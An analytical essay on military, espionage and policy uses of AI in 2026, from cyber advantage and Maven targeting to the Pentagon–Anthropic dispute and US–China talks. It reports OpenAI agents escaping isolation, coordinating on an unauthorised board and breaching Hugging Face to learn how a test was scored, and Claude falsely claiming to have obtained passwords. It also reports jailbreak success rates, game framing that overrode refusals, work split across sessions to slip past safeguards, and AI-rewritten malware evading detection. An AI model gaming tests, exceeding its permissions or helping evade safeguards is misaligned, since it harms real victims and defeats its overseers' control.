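*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) suggests comparing these models to biological research that could protect public health or cause an epidemic. Governments review the riskiest of these research projects but don't treat them as weapons. One criterion the paper discusses is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, which would exclude ordinary objects such as kitchen knives. This comparison fits the test results better than the one with nuclear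 weapons, particularly for cyberattack and biology, where the same skill can be used to protect or to harm.

### Attack against defence

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, thinks the first country to use AI well in cyber conflict gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says that country can repair its own software before anyone attacks it. It can also plant ways into a rival's systems and use them to deter the rival from attacking.

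Danzig doesn't expect superintelligence to make all this irrelevant, and he worries that armed forces will wait for it. He recalls that some people thought nuclear weapons made strong conventional forces unnecessary, but later found they still needed those forces for smaller conflicts.

How fast the advantage perishes depends on how fast the rival finds and repairs the same flaws. If it removes a fifth of those remaining each month, the share left after t months is

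0.8ᵗ.

After six months, 26% of the flaws remain. An attack that needs three particular flaws would then work only about 2% of the time, because all three must still be there.

The best closed models currently keep a lead in hacking skill over open-weight models for about six months. In tests that AISI published in July 2026, open-weight models trailed by about four months on short hacking tasks and seven on simulated networks, The Decoder reports. AISI says the lag was six to ten months in 2025, but cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in capability.

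An advantage can be more dangerous if it won't last. A warhead will still work in ten years, so its owner can wait. But a government that knows its best attack will probably be useless within a few months has a reason to use it if a crisis comes before then.

Defenders benefit from the same models. They have the source code, can search it for flaws before release, and don't need to hide. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. OpenAI is also giving selected defenders access to Astra's full hacking skills, while the ordinary version refuses hacking requests. This gives defenders a head start until attackers have an equally good model or find a way round the refusals.

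Refusals alone won't stop a determined attacker for long. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI therefore adds separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

Defenders also need skilled staff to get the most out of the models. AISI used frontier models to test the security of its own cloud systems and found settings that weakened it. This made the systems safer, but the most useful results came from methods in which staff did more of the work themselves. A government institute with many AI specialists can do that more easily than a small hospital or a town's water company.

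## Reported use by armed forces and attackers

Armed forces, spies and criminals already use language models. News that an operation "used AI" is not very informative, because the term covers both a chatbot that summarises documents and image software that picks out missile launchers in satellite photographs. More useful questions are what the model did, who says so, and whether events would have gone differently without it. Any answer to the last question is partly guesswork, because nobody can repeat the operation without the model.

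### The Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that the forces had used Claude through Palantir, which supplies software to the Pentagon. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the raid as well as beforehand, but Axios could not find out what for. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*.

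The raid in Venezuela might well have succeeded without a language model. American forces caught Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in January 1990 and killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011 without one. No Americans died in the Venezuela raid, and Cuba and Venezuela said they lost dozens of soldiers and security staff. Surprise, training and air power could explain that difference. Claude may have helped officers read incoming intelligence faster, which matters when a target moves, but no public evidence shows that it did.

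### A thousand targets in a day

More is known about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the war showed AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, wrote in November that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days (*AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, The Washington Institute). Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map.

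*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the research centre CSIS, describes how the system is used to find and strike targets. Image-recognition models scan satellite pictures and drone video and draw a box around anything that looks like a target. A person checks these labels. The software then uses distance, fuel and time to rank the weapons that could hit the target, and the user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

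Language models, which came later, let analysts question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to a book on Maven, an unnamed official said they made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If those figures are right, image recognition would cut a ten-hour job to one hour and a language model would then cut it to 12 minutes, so most of the time saved would come from the older kind of AI.

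Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Maven does not need Claude. The parts that merge data and assess damage are older than language models, and Claude mainly helps the other parts work together. Newspaper accounts sound more dramatic. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, but "the system" there refers to Maven as a whole.

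American forces may have used another language model alongside Claude. In a sworn court statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He said Maven and Grok together had helped American forces send 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*. If Claude and Grok can fill the same role, the Pentagon doesn't need either one in particular, though it might still be worse off without any language model.

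The best measurement of Maven's value comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in those exercises performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so most of the reduction in staff probably came from other software.

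Faster planning also helps only up to a point. If planners can prepare P targets a day and the available aircraft and missiles can hit W, the number of strikes a day is

min(P, W).

With P at 200 and W at 500, better software could more than double the number of strikes, but raising P above 500 would add none. In Iran the average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's total. The decline has several possible causes, including a target list that planners had prepared before the war. Faster planning also cannot make up for a shortage of targets worth hitting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had told the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted".

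AI may have been more useful to aircrews. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time for intelligence to reach aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 200 kilometres in 25 minutes, so a warning about a missile battery that took that long could arrive after the crew had flown past it. Faster delivery is an advantage in a war, though the general did not say that a language model provided it.

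### Errors that travel faster

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. In September, Bloomberg reported that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven to choose targets. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

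This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had worked from outdated maps. AI plausibly changes how long anyone looks at each target. If 20 people each worked one 12-hour shift to handle 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. The true staffing in Iran is secret. RTÉ reports Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision, but that assurance means much less if each target gets 14 minutes than if it gets 24 hours.

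A language model had a clearer effect on events in spring 2026, when an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii used a chatbot to study a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a standard intelligence report, so other officers took it for ordinary intelligence.

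Officials looked at the report more closely and called the operation off when armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises CNN's account, which relies on four unnamed sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration, since China might only have protested if its ship had been boarded. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also attributes the account to CNN, so neither article independently confirms it. If the sources are right, the operation would not have begun without the chatbot's mistake.

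### Too unreliable to pull the trigger

In February, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits, which soon brought legal pressure on his company. He said frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. In a statement that Marcus publicised, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, similarly called it "ludicrous even to suggest" using them in such weapons.

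Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, agrees about the limitations but puts half the blame on Anthropic. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, she says the company pushed "ridiculous hype" and then warned against the uses that the hype encouraged. She may be right about the earlier marketing, but Amodei's statement is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch because it put military business at risk.

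A small error rate can produce mostly wrong targets when real ones are rare. Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. If it recognises 95% of the military buildings and mistakes 1% of the rest for military ones, it would mark 95 military buildings and 99 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be wrong. A person with enough time to check the targets could remove most of the 99.

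In November 2026, Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, published the results of a test of their judgement. Vals gave models from eight companies satellite photographs of the Minab school from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the base, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69% of trials. Models that refused at first often agreed once the researchers described the battlefield as a game.

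Vals sometimes asked for three targets, which encourages a model to find three, and coverage of the test includes no figure for how often a trained analyst would have marked the school. The test also can't show that Claude had any part in the strike. Anthropic responded that the test measures image recognition, not performance in a real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. But autonomous weapons would depend on image recognition, and Anthropic repeated that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons.

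None of this applies to automation in general. Heather Roff, who drafted the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, points out in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* that the Pentagon has used predictable algorithms for decades, including in missile defence. Shooting at incoming missiles is a much narrower problem than telling a school from a barracks.

### Two million users

Armed forces mostly use language models for work that doesn't directly involve weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026) say that the Pentagon is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat". The Pentagon's main everyday tool is GenAI.mil, a secure platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

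The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million in June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok for its 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Later that month an official said that more than 2 million people had used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

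These figures come from officials who promote the platform, and the reports don't count users consistently. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, says only that 1.5 million workers use it. Logins also don't measure whether anyone saved time. Hale's title indicates that writing reports for Congress is one of the uses officials are proudest of.

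Small time savings would still add up across an organisation as large as the Pentagon. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, or about 1.2 hours in a 40-hour week. If 2 million Pentagon staff saved as much, the total would be 2.4 million hours a week, equal to 60,000 full-time jobs. Nobody has published such a measurement for the Pentagon, and staff might not spend the saved time on useful work.

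Good staff work has won wars, although it is not a weapon. In 1870 the Prussian general staff used carefully prepared railway timetables to bring more than 400,000 men to the French border in under three weeks. French infantry had the better rifle, but many French units were still waiting for men and supplies when the fighting began. Prussia won the main battles within about six weeks. An army that uses AI to order spare parts sooner or read captured documents overnight could gain in the same way. A rival can copy such gains, and they fit Ding's theory of diffusion much better than they fit the comparison with nuclear weapons.

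### Espionage and theft

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations around the world. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, according to Fortune (2025). According to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*, the company claimed that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. If the hackers had to do only 10% to 20% of the work, and their effort was what limited the number of attacks, the same team could run five to ten times as many.

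Anthropic itself reported that the hackers broke into only a small number of the 30 targets. It also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its findings.

By September 2026 the thefts were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole email from at least eight victims and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system from another. When security software detected one of their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer detected it.

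This makes defence harder, because attackers used to lose days of work each time defenders learned to recognise a new program. But the group was already formidable before it had language models. In 2020 it got into about nine American federal agencies through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds. AI seems to have made a capable service faster and cheaper to run, without letting it reach targets it couldn't reach before.

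Anthropic makes a bolder claim about criminals, which CyberScoop summarises as state hackers losing their skill advantage over them. In one example, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data for ransom, went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in 34 hours.

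Uplift, or how much more a person can do with AI's help, is harder to establish. Anthropic judges it by how fast, widely and deeply an attacker operates, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. In 2024, ShinyHunters was already offering data on what it said were 560 million Ticketmaster customers. The novice biology trial did have a comparison group, and its result was much less clear than people's impressions might have suggested.

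### A rocket that failed

Only one of the conventional weapons projects in Anthropic's September report reached a live test. It belonged to a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic says the group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software, which steers and steadies a missile in flight. One copy of Claude wrote the code, another did research, and a third reviewed the code.

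Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. It eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service, but the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude before Anthropic closed the accounts.

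Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, expects more such cases because AI spreads expertise. A commenter on his post objects that steering a rocket with phone parts is a second-year student project, and that free software for it already exists. The objection is reasonable for the small rocket but much weaker for a multistage missile. Anthropic's Jacob Klein says that models a year earlier were worse at improving missile or drone software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

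Still, the group needed engines, propellant and an airframe that could survive the flight, as well as software. With Iranian help, the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, had already fired missiles at Israel, close to 2,000 kilometres away. If the group belongs to that movement, Claude was helping it develop something its allies could already supply.

Anthropic's other weapons cases also stop short of the battlefield.

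| Who | What they made with Claude | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of exploding drones that could choose human targets without approval | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Researcher in China with apparent military links | About 16 programs for jamming and suppressing air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario | Twelve versions of the software |
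| Apparent Chinese arms manufacturer | A proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes | Documents and parts of the control software |
| User linked to Iran | Handbooks for tracking American warships from public data | Handbooks compiled; Anthropic reports no attack that used them |

Much of this is also staff work. The torpedo proposal went through many drafts, with Claude acting as a hostile reviewer, and an American officer might use GenAI.mil in much the same way before a budget meeting. The Russian drones differ because their makers planned to let a small language model decide when to attack. Amodei's objection will not restrain people who accept more civilian deaths, or who see no civilians in the area they plan to attack.

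Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. In one, researchers wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the platform the researchers used then began sending sensitive requests to a competitor's model. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete application for research on immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm, and such work can also lead to vaccines. The five cases show interest in using AI for dangerous biology, but they consist of plans, proposals and computer designs, and none involves a weapon made with AI.

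The clearest success was a domestic surveillance system in Mali. One person, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build it for the state intelligence service. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks and can write a report on any number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic closed the account, but the system still works because it runs on Mali's own computers with a different model. Governments could already buy surveillance systems from specialist companies, but it seems new that one subscriber could do so much of the engineering.

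### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

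Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

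These incidents would not have happened without AI, since no person had chosen the targets. The victims were real organisations, which also answers a doubt about the laboratory results, which came from simulated networks without defenders. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and none of the incidents caused large-scale damage. They are evidence that AI is dangerous more than that it gives a state power, because a state cannot threaten a rival with an accident it does not control, and the same agents might attack its own systems.

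### What nobody has measured

Secrecy could hide both successes and failures. The Pentagon declined to say whether it was using Claude in Iran, citing operational security, and a commander who had found a decisive use for a model would have good reason to keep it secret. The accounts that do emerge often come from people with an interest to defend, for example a budget, a contract or a reputation.

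Developers' evidence has different gaps. Anthropic can read what people ask Claude, but it often can't see what they do with the answers, and it knows only about the misuse it detects. It can't see attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, and several people in its September report used local models alongside Claude. The report also includes almost no misuse of Anthropic's strongest models, so it may understate how much those models could help an attacker.

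Even for the Iran war, where AI use was heaviest, nobody has published a measure of AI's effect. Cooper says that American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. O'Connor wrote in late November that the war was still going on, with Iran attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian deaths, says that a military can't know whether its AI tools help unless it assesses their effects.

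A better measurement would separate the language model's contribution from that of image recognition. In an exercise, the Pentagon could give some units a language model and others the same Maven software without one, then compare how many targets each group found and how many it got right. Such an exercise could not show who would win a war.

Japan announced its surrender in August 1945, six days after the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, though historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. No reported use of AI has had an effect close to that. Even among cyberattacks, the costliest known case is probably NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that did about $10 billion of damage without the use of a language model.

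The lack of victory in Iran is weaker evidence against AI's strategic importance than it looks. The United States also had nuclear weapons during the Korean and Vietnam wars and won neither, yet the bomb was plainly strategic. Iran does count against the idea that today's models give their owner a decisive advantage, since the country with the strongest models could not impose its will on a much weaker one.

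## How governments treat the technology

Governments can see classified results that outsiders can't, so their actions are a clue to those results. If the Pentagon had privately found that a model could win wars, it would probably hide the model, take it over, or try to deny it to everyone else. Such steps take money and political effort, so they are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches, though officials can be wrong.

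Heavy American and Chinese spending on AI could reflect each government's fear of the other more than two separate judgements that the technology works. Similarly, the American officials who funded work on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 believed in it partly because they thought a rival did. In December 1958 Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one. The report was false, but it helped the American programme's supporters argue for more money. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

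### The law of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed a year after Hiroshima, shows how a government behaves when it is sure a technology is decisive. The Act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country and of nearly every plant that could make it. Companies could run the plants as contractors, as General Electric did at the Hanford plutonium plant.

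Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making bombs, fissile material or nuclear power was secret from the moment it was created unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Anyone who passed it on in order to harm the United States could be executed. The Act also stopped the US from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Congress didn't let private companies own enriched uranium until 1964.

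| | Atomic energy under the 1946 Act | AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key material | The state owns all fissile material | Companies own the chips, but need licences for some exports |
| Production | A public monopoly, with private contractors | Private companies train models for their own purposes |
| Information | Secret unless the state releases it | The company decides what to publish |
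| Customers | The state decides who may use the technology | Members of the public can use most models |
| Foreign access | Closed, even to Britain | Open for most models, restricted for the best chips |

### Chips for China

Export controls are the closest AI equivalent to the 1946 Act. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

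Beijing threatened countermeasures, and it could resume its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of that ban was due to run out later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington has risked losing these minerals to restrict chips, which suggests it thinks the chips matter a great deal.

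Yet the United States also sells AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. HeadTopics reports that Trump has since suggested that Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

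The United States aims to keep China behind in AI, without permanently denying it any particular chip. The same policy would make no sense for plutonium. A bomb from 1945 could still destroy a city in 1948, so the United States had no reason to sell its old bombs when it built better ones. An AI chip loses relative value much faster. If the world's total AI computing power keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 11-fold in two years and 35-fold in three, and each existing chip's share of the total will shrink accordingly. The United States treats fighter aircraft similarly. It has sold the F-16 to many countries, while Congress barred exports of the F-22.

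An export licence requirement doesn't by itself show that officials consider a technology a superweapon. In 2000 Japan put export controls on the PlayStation 2 games console because its graphics hardware might be useful for guiding missiles.

Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while the country builds its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, and China may be getting better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. But if Beijing is choosing to do without H200s, it presumably expects a long contest in which independence matters more than extra computing power this year, since a government that thought the race would end in 2028 would buy every chip it could.

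Disagreements within the administration also shape American policy. HeadTopics reports that Bessent was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. The rules in force in any one month may therefore not reflect a single American view of AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to date the events that followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's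 chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the designation under each. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under that law, calling it "illegal and baseless" and unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that act by two votes to one.

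The majority accepted that a supplier can be a risk without meaning harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery. The dissenting judge thought that the 2018 law, too, requires malicious intent.

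The 2018 designation therefore remains in force, while Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) describes a permanent injunction against the broader one. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. He notes that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

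Hegseth's demand shows that the Pentagon values language models enough to fight publicly over the terms. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what the Pentagon's suppliers do.

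The Pentagon, though, punished Anthropic by no longer buying its product, which it could do because it had other models to turn to. In 1946 the United States could not have dealt with a reluctant plutonium producer by going without plutonium. The appeals court's reasoning would also apply to an ordinary component such as a radio, since an army would avoid one that might switch itself off in battle.

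Michael's comments in May about Anthropic's Mythos model support the strategic view. He called it "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and repair software flaws, and said the whole government was dealing with it. He could think the model was important and still distrust the company without contradicting himself. A think tank aligned with Trump has also used Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI against the company, citing them when it took the Pentagon's side in court, as Foretek reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

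### Who decides on a release

In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements provided for cooperation on research and testing but gave the institute no power to forbid a release. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission could keep any discovery in the field secret.

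The White House chose voluntary rules again in September 2026. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. American law already requires listed companies to have an outside auditor and a board committee for their accounts. The accord sets out similar oversight for AI safety, but it has no legal force. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

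The US government has also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) supports these models partly because foreign businesses and researchers may adopt them as standards, which it describes as having geostrategic value. Governments keep the designs of their nuclear weapons secret. The plan treats AI as strategic in the way a widely used currency is, because the country that supplies it benefits when others depend on it.

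### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held the first official AI dialogue of their current series in September 2026, during a round of trade talks. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, United Daily News reports. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

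The governments then set the next round for 27 November, United Daily News reports. It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement in 2024, about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

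The incident channel resembles the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It could be useful if runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide within hours whether this was an attack. But the hotline connected two governments that already knew what a nuclear attack was. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, which events they must report, and how quickly.

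These talks are modest compared with nuclear arms talks. Finance and trade officials run them, and Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation of the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Still, the use of crisis channels suggests that Washington and Beijing consider AI more dangerous than ordinary commercial software. Most likely, both take the risk of accidents seriously, but neither thinks the other is about to gain a decisive weapon.

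### China's plan to spread AI

China's main AI policy document, the *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI+" Initiative*, is about ordinary use. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025. It names six areas for AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets adoption targets for new smart devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The document also supports open-source AI communities and calls for more computing power, data and trained staff.

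China's industrial plan, which aims for 90 percent adoption, is close to what Ding's theory of diffusion would recommend. It looks nothing like the Atomic Energy Act, since a state can't keep a technology secret if it wants adoption that wide. But a published industrial plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese military is doing. The targets may also encourage officials to count installations that nobody uses.

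Some of Beijing's advisers use a different comparison. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development came first and restrictions should apply to systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. These experts' opinions are not state policy, but they are consistent with the State Council's document.

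### Would a state leave a bomb in private hands?

Critics of the nuclear comparison can argue from all this that governments, which have the best information, don't think AI is like a nuclear weapon. Every leading state lets private companies own AI and sell access to it, which no state would allow with a nuclear weapon.

The usual objection to judging a technology by how governments treat it is that policy lags behind. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. The American government's first uranium committee received $6,000 for its research, and the army didn't take charge until 1942. Government spending in 1940 would have made fission look unimportant.

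A lag explains slow legislation well, but it explains less about AI than it did about fission. In 1940 officials had to rely on physicists to tell them what a bomb might do. Today officials use the models themselves, can test some before release, and have heard warnings from the people who build them. They can also act quickly when they want to, as Hegseth did when he blacklisted Anthropic five days after its refusal.

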